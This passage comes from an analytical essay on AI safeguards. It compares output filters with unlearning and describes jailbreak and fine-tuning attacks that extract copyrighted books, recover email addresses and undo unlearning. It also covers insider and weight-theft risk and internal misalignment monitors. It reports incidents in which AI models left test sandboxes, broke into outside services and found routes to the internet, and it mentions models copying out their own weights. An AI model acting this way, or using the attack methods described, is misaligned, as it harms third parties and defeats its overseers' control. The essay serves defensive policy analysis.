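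These figures show how much unlearning would add behind a filter. If the filter has a 0.1% leak rate and the original model always answers correctly once a request gets through, an attacker has a 63% chance of getting at least one correct answer in 1,000 attempts. If concept redirection cuts correct answers by 71%, that chance falls to about 25%. But an attacker who knows about the weakness will ask in multiple-choice form, which raises the chance to 53%. With the model trained to say "I don't know", the chance is 61%, hardly lower than without unlearning.

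Filters can also fail when the form of a question changes. The classifier that caught every forgotten author in English missed most of them in Russian and Chinese. The difference in late 2026 is in how the safeguards are trained and maintained. Anthropic trains its classifiers on thousands of disguised requests and retrains them when somebody finds a new disguise, whereas the unlearning methods in the table failed on an ordinary exam format. The comparison is indirect, because Ye and colleagues studied facts about celebrities in small models without filters. Until someone tests both safeguards on the same large model, the evidence favors filters for users who can only send queries, with unlearning as a modest addition.

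### Books from production models

Deployed safeguards have a worse record with copyrighted text. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to extract whole books from four commercial services through their ordinary interfaces. They first checked whether a model would continue a short passage from a book, using a jailbreak if it refused, and then repeatedly asked for more. They counted only long stretches of text that matched the book almost word for word.

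Without a jailbreak, Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 76.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and Grok 3 reproduced 70.3%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused at first, but once jailbroken it reproduced some books nearly in full, with a recovery rate as high as 95.8%. GPT-4.1 took up to about 20 times as many attempts to get started, then refused to continue, and reproduced only 4% of the novel.

All four models date from 2025, and their makers may have improved the safeguards since. The settings also differed between models, so the percentages do not rank the companies. But the study needed only one success from each service, so it still shows what can happen when a provider filters for one purpose and neglects another. A request for the next page of a children's novel looks nothing like a request for a weapon. The obvious remedy is an output filter that compares long passages with protected books,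 which is much easier than judging whether an answer about chemistry is dangerous. However, near-verbatim recovery is strong evidence that the weights encode the book, and an output filter would not remove it from them.

### Which aims can tolerate a leak

A leak rate that is acceptable for one purpose can be too high for another, partly because leaks differ in how much they add to what people can already get. Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreak severity, which runs from 0 to 4, includes this factor, along with how many tasks a technique unlocks, how much work it takes to turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. In the company's example, a jailbroken model identifies Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software. This would have been a serious leak in December 2021, before any tool could find the flaw, but it scores 0 today because every scanner detects it.

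The risk from leaks also depends on how many answers the user needs. Monitoring is good at stopping long projects, as Redwood Research's calculation showed, so narrow leaks are tolerable there if they stay rare and the provider fixes them. A universal jailbreak would not be tolerable, and for the gravest harms a provider has to decide whether the remaining chance of one is low enough. Even a low leak rate per attempt can still mean some leaks among very many users.

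A short secret, by contrast, can be lost in a single answer of perhaps ten words. The woman hiding from a violent former partner loses her protection the first time the service gives out her address, and retraining the classifier the next day does not help her. A filter is still worth having because most people will not ask a thousand times, and limiting repeated questions about one private person would help. But even a leak rate of 0.1% is too high if the threat is a persistent individual.

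Copyright falls between these cases. A publisher worried about lost sales may tolerate a stray paragraph but will object to a service that can reproduce 95.8% of a book. A good filter could meet a duty to keep long copied passages out of the outputs nearly all the time.

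## What changes when customers can fine-tune the model

A fine-tuning API lets customers change a model's weights, as someone who holds the weights could, but without seeing them. If a law firm uploads a few thousand of its own letters, for example, those letters determine how the weights of its private copy change. The developer tested one model before release but now runs a slightly different one for each customer, and a customer's examples may have weakened the original model's refusal training or unlearning.

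The developer still has more control than it would if it published the weights. It can screen the customer's training examples, change the customer's copy of the model again after training, and filter the responses. Response filters are especially important here because they are outside the weights, so fine-tuning can't alter them.

### Novels that came back

Developers train their models not to recite copyrighted books. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) tested whether fine-tuning undoes this training. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro through the companies' own services, and DeepSeek-V3.1, an open-weight model, on a separate platform. The models were trained to expand plot summaries into full passages of prose, a task that a maker of writing software might choose. The researchers then gave the models summaries of books left out of the fine-tuning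 and compared the output with the real text. In all, they tested 81 copyrighted books by 47 authors.

The main measure is the share of a book's words that the model reproduced in runs of at least five words, pooled over many attempts and excluding phrases already in the summary. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o scored 7.4% on average and never copied more than 26 words in a row. After fine-tuning, the models reproduced as much as 85% to 90% of some books, with single runs of more than 460 words.

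Those figures describe the extreme cases. When the researchers trained on one author and tested on others, the average score was 48.5%, but more than three quarters of the matching words were in runs of only five to nine words. Runs of 50 words or more made up 5.6% of the matching words, or roughly 3% of an average book. The models reproduced more of the text of popular books. The table lists the five cases with the most copying in long runs.

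| Book | Model | Words in runs of 5 or more | Words in runs of 50 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Coraline* | GPT-4o | 91.9% | 68.9% |
| *The Hunger Games* | GPT-4o | 79.2% | 43.6% |
| *Twilight* | GPT-4o | 85.9% | 43.6% |
| *Sapiens* | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.1% | 41.6% |
| *Sapiens* | GPT-4o | 68.1% | 24.1% |

Models fine-tuned only on Haruki Murakami's novels reproduced text by more than 30 other writers. In a test on *The Handmaid's Tale*, fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's public-domain novels worked about as well as fine-tuning on Murakami's. Fine-tuning on machine-written stories recovered almost no long passages. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to pretraining, since the models had almost certainly learned from Woolf's novels but not from those stories. Fine-tuning on text seen in pretraining seems to restore access to other text seen then.

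They checked this explanation on Llama-3.1-405B, which Meta published in versions from before and after it was trained as an assistant. The earlier version scored as high as 92.0%. The assistant scored between 10.5% and 24.5%, and fine-tuning it on Murakami raised its score to between 49.7% and 80.3%. Training the model as an assistant had therefore hidden most of the books without removing them.

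This method is impractical for pirating a novel because the researchers wrote each summary from the passage they hoped to recover, so anyone repeating the experiment would already need the book. Accidental copying is a more realistic problem. About 40% of GPT-4o's copied runs of more than 20 words came from a different part of the book than the summary described. A novelist who tunes a model for style could therefore receive another writer's sentences unrequested. This possibility also matters for copyright claims against developers.

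Google's output filter helped, but it was incomplete. Gemini often returned an empty response with a recitation code, the book's title and the position of the match, and these blocks lowered some of its scores. The filter blocked some responses that copied *Sapiens*, but the model still reproduced more than 40% of that book in long runs. Liu and colleagues infer that Google's servers hold copies of the books for comparison. They doubt that better filters or more refusal training will solve the problem while the books remain in the pretraining data. They may be too pessimistic about long copied passages, because checking every response against a full copy is much simpler than looking for dangerous chemistry.

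Screening the uploads would have done little, since nothing in Woolf's novels would trigger a filter for harmful or copyrighted material. *Fundamental limitations in defending LLM finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, found current defenses against fine-tuning misuse ineffective, so a provider can't secure a fine-tuning service by checking uploaded examples one at a time.

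### Email addresses without new private data

An attacker can sometimes extract private facts by fine-tuning a model without any real examples to train on. *Sleeping Secrets* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) showed this with six small open models that had learned pairs of names and email addresses from the Enron archive, a public collection of a bankrupt energy company's messages. Further training on unrelated encyclopedia text had made the models worse at recalling the addresses. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on its own guesses, without supplying any real addresses.

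Recall of 100 target addresses rose by 6 to 21 percentage points, with the largest gain in GPT-2 Medium, from 42% to 63%. To check whether the training had merely taught the model to guess better, the researchers applied the same weight changes to a matching model that had never seen the target addresses. That model scored 13% both before and after. In another test, the guesses concerned only people absent from the private data, and none contained a target address. GPT-2 Medium still reached 57.3%.

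Li and colleagues explain mathematically how training on one set of facts can bring back another. Let L_T be the loss on the target facts and g_T its gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights raises that loss fastest. Let g_S be the gradient for the customer's training examples. One small training step of size η moves the weights by −η · g_S, and the target loss becomes approximately

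L_T − η · ⟨g_T, g_S⟩

where the brackets denote the inner product, which is positive when the two directions broadly agree. If it is positive and the step is small enough, the target loss falls even though the two sets share no names or answers. A lower loss makes the target facts more probable but doesn't guarantee that the model will output them. The formula also shows why a screener would struggle, because the agreement depends on the model's gradients as well as on the uploaded text.

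The effect is limited to facts that follow a pattern. Many people's email addresses resemble their names, and many Enron employees shared a domain. When the researchers replaced the part before the @ sign with random characters, recall was 1% both before and after the attack. An earlier version of the attack also gained almost nothing on addresses outside Enron's own domain. A woman's street address has no such connection with her name, so this attack would probably not recover it.

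Fine-tuning on real private records makes a stronger attack than fine-tuning on the model's own guesses. On one of the models, OPT-1.3B, fine-tuning on 50 genuine pairs raised recall of the other addresses to 69.7%, compared with 30.0% when the guesses were used. A customer with an old staff directory could therefore be more dangerous than one with no real records.

### What unlearning adds here

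Li and colleagues also attacked two versions of GPT-2 Medium that had undergone negative preference optimization, the gentler variant of gradient ascent. Fine-tuning on the model's own guesses raised recall from 71.0% to 71.3% in the version with moderate unlearning and left it at 32.0% in the version with strong unlearning. Recall rose far more in the models where it had declined during unrelated training.

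A customer's training can undo refusals and restore facts that the model learned but later training made inaccessible. This supports changing the weights for a fine-tuning service more directly than the evidence from ordinary APIs does. If unlearning makes those facts harder to restore, it offers protection that an input filter cannot, and it still protects the customer's copy when a response gets past the output filter.

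The support is modest, though. Both unlearned models still revealed a great deal before the attack, and the moderate one revealed more than the model whose recall had only faded. A method can resist further recovery without having hidden much. The researchers tried one unlearning method on one small model and did not repeat the test with real private records. Deeb and Roger had trained unlearned models on some true facts and recovered most of the others, including when the unlearning method was a form of gradient ascent. The attack also needs the model's token probabilities and direct control of its training, which a commercial service may not provide. All six models had at most about four billion parameters.

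The results were worse for dangerous knowledge. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (McKinney, Thudi and colleagues, 2026) reports fine-tuning Zephyr-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, for 200 steps after three kinds of unlearning. Nearly all of the original accuracy on WMDP's biology questions returned. For RMU and ELM, two established methods, ordinary Wikipedia text was enough to restore it. K-FADE, the paper's own method, resisted fine-tuning on Wikipedia better but failed when the model was trained on harmless biology papers. A pharmaceutical company could easily upload such papers for honest reasons and get back a model with the dangerous knowledge restored.

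### Putting the unlearning back

McKinney and colleagues propose that the provider unlearn again after each customer's training, without paying for a new round of unlearning. It first unlearns the original model once and stores the difference between the new and old weights. When a customer's training finishes, the provider adds that difference to the customer's copy:

θ_served = θ_customer + (θ_unlearned − θ_original)

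Each θ is a complete set of weights. Applying the stored change takes one addition per weight, and the customer cannot undo it because the provider does it last, on its own servers. The same is true of an output filter, except that a filter acts on the response instead of the model.

A stored change is useful only if it has little effect on everything else, and K-FADE aims for this from the start. Let F be a quantity that grows as the forget-set text becomes less probable. For a small change δ to the weights, the method looks for the δ that

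maximizes ⟨∇F, δ⟩, subject to ½ · δᵀGδ ≤ ε

where ∇F is the direction in which F rises fastest, and G is a matrix that measures how strongly a change in the weights shifts the model's output probabilities on the retain set. The constraint caps that shift at ε. The solution points in the direction G⁻¹∇F, so the method makes large changes only where they barely affect the retained material. For a model with seven billion weights, G would have seven billion rows and as many columns. K-FADE approximates it by treating each layer separately and describing each layer's part with two much smaller matrices.

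Before any fine-tuning, K-FADE lowered Zephyr's accuracy on WMDP biology from 64.3% to 30.1%, about as far as RMU and ELM did. Accuracy on MMLU, which tests general knowledge, fell from 58.4% to 57.2%. On 30,000 everyday instructions, K-FADE changed the model's output probabilities just over half as much as RMU did.

Adding K-FADE's stored change after fine-tuning lowered accuracy on dangerous biology again, even when the researchers had trained the copy directly on the forget set. The changes from RMU and ELM transferred less well. K-FADE restored only part of the original effect, so this method can weaken a recovered capability but cannot guarantee its absence. It presumably stops working if fine-tuning moves the weights too far.

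Someone who knew about the stored change could try to train the copy to withstand it, so a provider would need to test whether this works before relying on the method. The provider would also have to check for damage to its product, since K-FADE makes Zephyr produce gibberish on some questions about virology, cell biology and genetics. A customer who paid to train a biology assistant would notice this immediately, while a law firm might never see it. A provider could waive the change for verified biologists, as some services already do with filters.

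McKinney and colleagues don't propose their method for meeting deletion requests, and they acknowledge that it can't protect published weights, because anyone who holds the weights can train the model again after the method has been applied. But if the results hold on much larger models, the method gives a provider that offers fine-tuning through an API a plausible second safeguard for very little money.

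### OpenAI closes its service

The largest recent change to fine-tuning was OpenAI's decision to close its self-serve service, which was unrelated to unlearning. The service opened in August 2023, and OpenAI later reported that thousands of organizations had used it to train hundreds of thousands of models. In May 2026, the company announced that it would close the service in stages. It first closed it to new organizations, then to customers who had not used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days, according to *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026). The remaining active customers can start new training jobs until January 6, 2027, according to a notice quoted on the company's developer forum in *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*. Their finished models will keep running until OpenAI retires the base models.

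OpenAI gave commercial reasons for the closure. In its email to developers, as quoted by Sawers, it said that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions much better and that prompting is now cheaper and faster, so fewer customers need fine-tuning. The quoted passages do not mention safety, so the closure should not be read as a response to the attacks above, although it will prevent anyone from using them through this service.

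The service had already become narrower. One customer complained in another forum thread, *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, that only versions of GPT-4.1 and the reasoning model o4-mini could still be tuned. Both models date from April 2025, so a customer who broke their safeguards would have had access to a much weaker model than the company's best.

When one developer stops offering fine-tuning, customers can still get it elsewhere. Other developers were still offering it in May. Sawers reported that businesses could tune Google's Gemini models through Vertex AI and Anthropic's Claude models through Amazon Bedrock, and anyone could tune an open-weight model.

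### Restricting access or changing the weights

If a provider closes its fine-tuning service, customers can no longer carry out any attack that involves training the model. This works equally well for the text of novels, email addresses and weapons knowledge, and nobody has to assemble a forget set or risk damaging the model. No current unlearning method comes close to doing all of this. The provider is then back to running a closed API, where well-maintained filters have a good record against dangerous requests.

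Legitimate customers lose out when a provider doesn't offer fine-tuning. OpenAI may be right that most of them can now get what they need from prompts, but a company with a specialized task may still want a tuned model. If it switches to an open-weight model, it will no longer have the original provider's filters or monitoring. This matters less for safety if the open model knows less about dangerous subjects, but the provider can't assume that it does.

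A provider can also restrict its fine-tuning service without closing it. It can accept only companies whose identity it has checked, withhold token probabilities, and keep its filters on for every tuned copy. It can offer only older models for tuning, as OpenAI in effect did. An honest customer could still restore dangerous knowledge by accident, but these measures make that knowledge harder to exploit.

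The provider could also offer a separate model for tuning, with dangerous material left out of its pretraining data. The Enron experiment gives some reason to think this would help, since the same weight changes recovered none of the target addresses from the model that had never seen them. Such a model could still learn from dangerous papers a customer uploaded, so the provider would need to screen for those. But harmless training would not bring back other dangerous knowledge, because the model would not have learned it in pretraining.

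For weapons knowledge, restricting access works better today, because a few hundred steps of ordinary training can undo current unlearning. Reapplying a change to the weights could add protection for the customers who still have access. For books, an output filter that compares every response with the full text is more direct than restricting access or changing the weights, if it also covers tuned copies. The private address needs a filter too, because a customer who already has other people's addresses could use them as training data.

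A provider that keeps its service open can measure this risk before any customer does by fine-tuning its own model on encyclopedia articles, public-domain novels and harmless biology papers, then repeating its safety tests with the filters off. If dangerous answers return after this ordinary training, the provider should not offer that model to customers it hasn't checked.

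## Staff access and stolen weights

Unlike customers, the staff who run that test work with the model without its filters. A thief who copies the weights also gets the unfiltered model. The company can supervise its staff and withdraw their access, but it has no control over a stolen copy.

### Who uses a model without its filters

Employees use a model well before customers do. OpenAI takes its most capable models through three stages (research, use by employees and public release) and requires a safety review before each move to the next, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. OpenAI acknowledges in *Securing our frontier model training environment* that models in development may not have completed their safety training. Researchers at the earliest stage may therefore be working with a model that hasn't yet learned to refuse, so a direct question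 may get an answer that would take a jailbreak to obtain after release.

Other employees get the model next, and it may then have access to the internet and the company's systems. Before that, OpenAI tests whether the model behaves as intended and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions. These tests can miss problems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that failed in new ways during limited internal use, after which the company paused access.

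Some people with inside access are not employees. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as outside organizations that evaluate the company's models and safeguards in a secure environment on its premises.

### Why staff may need the knowledge

Someone has to measure how dangerous a model is, and Google DeepMind recommends doing this with the safeguards off. Anthropic could measure Mythos 5.1's skill at writing browser exploits only with a version that would attempt them. The people who train a filter also need examples of harmful exchanges. After a suspected leak, they have to judge whether the answer was correct or only sounded correct, and a model without the knowledge can't help them.

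Staff also use a model's dangerous skills for defense. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). A model without knowledge of software attacks would be bad at this. The company could remove that knowledge from the public model and keep the original for its security team, but a dishonest team member could still misuse it.

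Hardly anyone at the company needs a model that can recall a private person's address. If a method could remove the address from the weights without damaging other knowledge, the staff would lose almost nothing. Removing knowledge of software attacks, however, could deprive them of a tool they rely on.

### What the monitors look for

In August 2026, OpenAI described an internal monitoring system that begins with small classifiers that read the model's activations at every token. The classifiers pass anything suspicious to increasingly powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions, its visible reasoning and the whole sequence of events. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system finding something. For the most serious alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The monitoring takes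 about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

By the end of October, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) listed four automated layers, with people responding to what the layers find. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Output also stops if the system itself goes down.

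These times are short enough to interrupt an attack that takes hours, but too long to protect a single fact. For example, a model that writes 50 tokens a second produces 1,750 tokens in 35 seconds, and a street address is only about ten tokens long.

The automated investigators look for unauthorized access, data theft, destructive behavior and attempts to defeat safeguards. Most of these are things a model might do while using tools, so the investigators might miss an employee who asks for a forbidden protocol in a plain chat. Companies need other measures for such cases, and OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* mentions access controls and an insider-risk program. OpenAI has also reduced standing privileges, the permissions that people or programs keep whether or not their current work requires them.

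### Careless staff, malicious insiders and agents

Staff access can lead to harm when someone makes a mistake or acts maliciously, or when a model acting as an agent does something nobody asked for. Each case needs a different safeguard.

| Source of harm | A filter on internal use | Permissions and isolation | Removal from the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless employee | Catches many accidental disclosures | Limit how far a mistake can spread | Prevents disclosure by the model, but not from files or lists |
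| Malicious insider | Works only if the insider can't switch it off or go around it | Stop people who have no need for access | Works if the insider can't retrain the model or find an older copy |
| Model acting as an agent | Does little if it checks only answers | Block routes to other systems, if they hold | Helps only if the harmful action needs the removed knowledge |

A careless employee might paste an unfiltered answer into a public document or connect the wrong version of a model to a product. Applying the customer filter to staff as well would prevent many of these mistakes and hinder only the few people who need unfiltered answers. Giving those people a separate tool would take less work than changing the weights.

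Malicious insiders are harder to stop because some of them need access for their work. Roger counted misuse by insiders among the reasons to remove knowledge. Removal would add protection against an employee who can query the bare model but not train it, whereas a filter would not. But an employee who handles weights may be able to retrain the model or load a version saved before the unlearning. Requiring a second employee's approval to load or copy an unfiltered model would help in both cases.

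Two incidents in July 2026 showed that filters and unlearning may do little about agents. According to Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026), three Anthropic models accessed or interacted with the systems of three outside organizations during hacking exercises. The models were told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left the internet available. The models got in through weak passwords and services that required no login. Anthropic found no evidence of lasting harm or stolen sensitive information.

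A filter on dangerous questions would not have helped there, since staff had deliberately set the models a hacking task. Cutting off the network would have prevented the break-ins, but removing rare knowledge of software flaws would not have, because trying a weak password takes very little expertise.

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports the other incident, in which OpenAI models left a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four unnamed services. OpenAI concluded that isolated computing environments alone could not contain highly capable models. In September, its monitors detected another research model using a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. OpenAI later had its own models attack the barriers,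 and the models found ways out of hardened virtual machines and new paths to the internet.

Permissions therefore need monitoring behind them. But neither requires the company to know in advance which facts an agent will use, and unlearning does.

### What the thief gets

The filters are separate software on the company's servers, so they aren't included in stolen weights. Without the filters, there is no difference between Fable and Mythos. The classifier that Anthropic trained in June also couldn't have fixed a stolen copy of Fable 5.

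Suppression protects a closed model only as long as the weights stay inside the company, so a developer that relies on suppression also relies on its security team to keep the weights there.

Stolen weights would still lack the unlearned knowledge, but only if the thief took the unlearned model. A company that serves an unlearned model to the public and the original to approved biologists has both on its servers, and a thief would prefer the original. The method that McKinney and colleagues proposed for fine-tuning services has a similar weakness because it stores the difference between the unlearned and original weights. A thief who took both the unlearned model and that difference could subtract the difference from the unlearned weights and recover the original exactly. To protect against theft, the company must delete the original and the checkpoints saved during its training, or guard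 them much better than the public model.

The size of a model's weights makes them harder to steal. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills a terabyte. OpenAI's defenses include egress controls, which restrict what leaves its network. If the servers holding the weights could send out only one gigabyte an hour, copying that terabyte would take 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. The same limit would not stop an employee who wanted only an address, which fits in fewer than 100 bytes.

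### RAND's five levels

In 2024, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND, an American policy research organization, wrote the standard reference on protecting weights. They warned that stealing weights would let an attacker directly access and exploit the most valuable part of a developer's work. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, counts 38 distinct attack methods in it. Nevo and colleagues estimated which attackers could use each method, and defined five security levels according to which attackers a system can probably keep out.

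| Level | Attackers the system should withstand |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make opportunistic attempts of moderate effort |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and malicious insiders |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by the leading state hacking organizations |
| SL5 | Operations that the most capable states treat as a top priority |

The levels are cumulative. Protection against insiders starts at SL3, so a company at SL2 may keep out an opportunistic hacker but not one of its own engineers. *Security*, an undated talk on protecting closed weights, estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with perhaps a few starting on parts of SL4. This was one person's guess, and the speaker acknowledged that companies don't publish such information. If the guess was about right, a developer's filters would have been secure against ordinary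 criminals at the time, but not against a determined state.

OpenAI reports that its stricter security standards for research environments brought "great cost and delays". According to *Securing AI from exfiltration*, security teams at AI companies try to improve protection without slowing development, and a separate group, the SL5 Task Force, is trying to make SL5 a standard that companies could adopt. The overview also mentions the danger of a model copying out its own weights. Such a model would start inside the network, as an insider does.

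### Deployment standards and security standards

Developers recognize this dependence in their safety frameworks, the policies that set out which safeguards a model needs as it becomes more dangerous. A deployment standard covers misuse through the product, usually with filters and account monitoring, and a security standard covers theft of the weights. Anthropic applied both when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, with the deployment measures aimed at weapons misuse.

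A little arithmetic shows why a developer needs both. Suppose the chance of serious misuse through the product is 1% a year, and the chance of serious misuse after a theft is 10%. If the two are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − (0.99 × 0.90) = 10.9%

A perfect filter would reduce this only to 10%, while halving the chance of misuse after a theft would reduce it to about 6%. These numbers are invented, but whenever theft is the more likely route to misuse, further work on the filter is a poor use of effort.

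OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers models subject to the EU's AI Act, likewise treats safety mitigations and security as separate parts. Security may have to come first. In August 2026, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that its Astra model might reach the "Critical" threshold for hacking ability in the company's *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI then required its strictest security for all training and testing of Astra. The model had no public users at that stage, so public filters could not have helped.

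### The incidents of autumn 2026

In October 2026, the startup Cathedral revealed that it had gained access to Anthropic's internal business systems. Its AI agents, working under Anthropic's bug bounty program, took less than 12 hours to find a way in through flaws in other companies' business software. They reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages. *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that Anthropic confirmed access to a limited set of sales, human resources and IT systems. Anthropic also said the researchers had earlier spent several days trying and failing to breach its own software directly.

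Anthropic says the intruders did not reach model weights, AI system code, or customers' conversations with its models. 凤凰网科技's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese account of reporting by *The Washington Post*, adds that Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that the company cut off access the same day. Anthropic accuses Cathedral of breaking the program's rules and exaggerating the national security significance. Cathedral replies that it kept its data access to a minimum. Alex Stamos, the security chief of another AI company, reviewed the findings for the newspaper and judged the problem real and important.

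The intrusion is evidence about the systems around the weights. Salaries and internal messages could help an attacker decide which employee to bribe or impersonate. The failed attacks on Anthropic's own software are mildly reassuring, but a few days' work by a startup is weak evidence of what a state could do in a year.

The OpenAI case concerned a suspected insider. On September 30, staff found a recording device plugged into the back of a conference room television. The FBI arrested an engineer on October 9, and prosecutors charged the engineer with intercepting or trying to intercept spoken conversations. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, the engineer had been near the room about six times in September without authority to use it. OpenAI dismissed the engineer and said it had "no indications"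 of improper access to weights, source code or customer data.

If the charge is true, a trusted employee was willing to spy on the company and got around a restriction on entering a room. Neither a filter nor unlearning can protect what people say in a meeting. The complaint doesn't explain why the engineer might have wanted the recordings.

Neither incident produced evidence that anyone took weights. But weights have leaked before through people who had permission to hold them. In 2023, someone posted Meta's first LLaMA model online after the company had shared it with approved researchers. In January 2024, the chief executive of the French developer Mistral confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked one of its models. If a thief kept the weights private, the theft might never be discovered. Two of the three organizations that Anthropic's models entered in July didn't know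 until Anthropic told them.

### Is unlearning worth its cost as insurance against theft?

Unlearning can reduce the harm from a theft that may never happen, but any damage it does to the model affects customers every day. To compare the two, let p be the chance of a theft in a given year and H the average harm that follows one. Let k be the share of that harm that depends on the withheld knowledge, and q the share of *that* harm which happens anyway because the thief restores the knowledge by retraining. Unlearning prevents the fraction k · (1 − q) of the harm. If C is the yearly value of the abilities it costs, it pays for itself as protection against theft when

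p · H · k · (1 − q) > C

The following figures are illustrative. Let p be 2% and H be $1 billion. OpenAI's governance framework uses the same amount of damage from a single incident as its threshold for systemic risk, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. Suppose only half of the harm depends on the withheld knowledge, because a stolen model is useful for many other crimes, and thieves restore that knowledge in 90% of the cases where it matters. Unlearning then prevents 5% of the harm, worth $1 million a year. If the service is worth $10 million a day to its users and unlearning reduces that by 0.1%, they lose $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year.

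| Change from the starting figures | Harm prevented per year | Ability lost per year | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1 million | $3.65 million | −$2.65 million |
| Chance of theft is 10% | $5 million | $3.65 million | +$1.35 million |
| Harm is $10 billion | $10 million | $3.65 million | +$6.35 million |
| Ability lost is 0.01% | $1 million | $0.365 million | +$0.635 million |
| No thief can restore the knowledge | $10 million | $3.65 million | +$6.35 million |
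| Every thief restores it | $0 | $3.65 million | −$3.65 million |
| Every thief restores it, and harm is $10 billion | $0 | $3.65 million | −$3.65 million |

Several inputs can change the sign, but if q is 100%, meaning every thief restores the knowledge, unlearning prevents nothing, however likely or harmful the theft. With the starting figures, unlearning is worthwhile only if q is below about 63%. The real q is probably much higher. Anyone who can steal weights from a well-guarded company can probably manage a short round of training, which is often enough to undo current unlearning. A less skilled thief could pass the weights to someone who can do the training.

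An advocate of unlearning might answer that the harm could be far more than $1 billion. If it were $100 billion, unlearning would need to prevent only 0.18% of it to justify the same loss of ability. This is a reasonable argument for unlearning a catastrophic capability, provided unlearning would actually prevent that 0.18%, but an effect that small would be very hard to measure.

Greater harm also raises the value of security in the same proportion. Halving the chance of theft halves the expected harm, whatever p and H are. With the starting figures, that is worth $10 million a year, ten times as much as unlearning, and it leaves the model's abilities intact. Even perfect removal of the withheld knowledge would only match that figure, because half of the harm doesn't depend on that knowledge. Better security has its own costs, but unless q falls a lot, a developer worried about theft should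 spend its next dollar on security.

Leaving the knowledge out of the pretraining data could lower q, since the thief would have to teach the model material it never had. The company's own staff would lose that knowledge too, unless they kept a second model that had it. That second model would need the strongest protection. For a private address, C is close to zero, so even a small chance of protecting it could justify the effort. A thief is unlikely to be looking for one woman's address, but if the thief posts the weights online, her former partner can ask the model for it without limit.

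## Openly released weights: whether unlearning survives tampering

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that users can then disable any filter that comes with the model, nobody can monitor what they do with it, and the developer can't take it back. In April 2025, OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o after outsiders found that it flattered users and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month.

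All three positions accept that filters fail when weights are openly released. Thaker and colleagues defended filters only for users who see only the model's outputs, and O'Brien and colleagues consider suppression plausible only where the developer monitors every interface to the model. Unlearning seems better suited to open release because it changes the weights themselves. But people who download the weights can change them again, so the value of unlearning depends on how much work it takes to undo.

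### Facts a model refuses to state but still recognizes

In November 2026, Proud and Fram, at the AI company Reflection, tested whether any existing method could remove a capability from a finished open-weight model in a way that withstood attacks and left neighboring skills intact. An edit had to do little damage to ordinary abilities and keep leakage below a fixed limit under every affordable attack and question format, with the weights rounded to the precision at which people will run the model. They used geography, film directors and a programming language as stand-ins for hazardous material.

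For the geography test, the researchers trained two copies of Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model, to refuse certain questions, and to name a wrong but plausible place if an attacker removed the refusals. Both copies refused all 159 test questions, such as what the capital of Canada is. The researchers then had a much smaller model propose possible answers and asked the defended models to say yes or no to each. When the true answer was among the candidates, the defended models gave it the strongest "yes" 90.8% of the time, compared with 96.2% for the original model, so the training had hidden the facts but left them mostly intact.

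An attacker would have gained little from this method. Over all 159 facts, including those for which the small model never proposed the right answer, it found 83.7%, while the small model's own majority answers were right for 85.2%. The result is good evidence that the facts were still in the weights, but an attacker looking for a rare fact would need another source of candidate answers.

RMU, which scrambles a model's internal activations on the forbidden material, did no better. Proud and Fram tried 24 versions of it on the same kind of facts. The deepest edits lowered the model's accuracy at picking the right completion to between 47% and 60%, but the yes-or-no method still found the true answer for every fact tested. All 24 versions also damaged other abilities more than the researchers had allowed.

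### A skill that returns after eight examples

Proud and Fram used the programming language Perl to stand in for a dangerous skill. They graded the model by running the programs it wrote. To pass, an edit had to keep the drop in the model's success rate below ten percentage points in each of two other languages, Python and Bash, and the rise in its loss on general text below 0.05.

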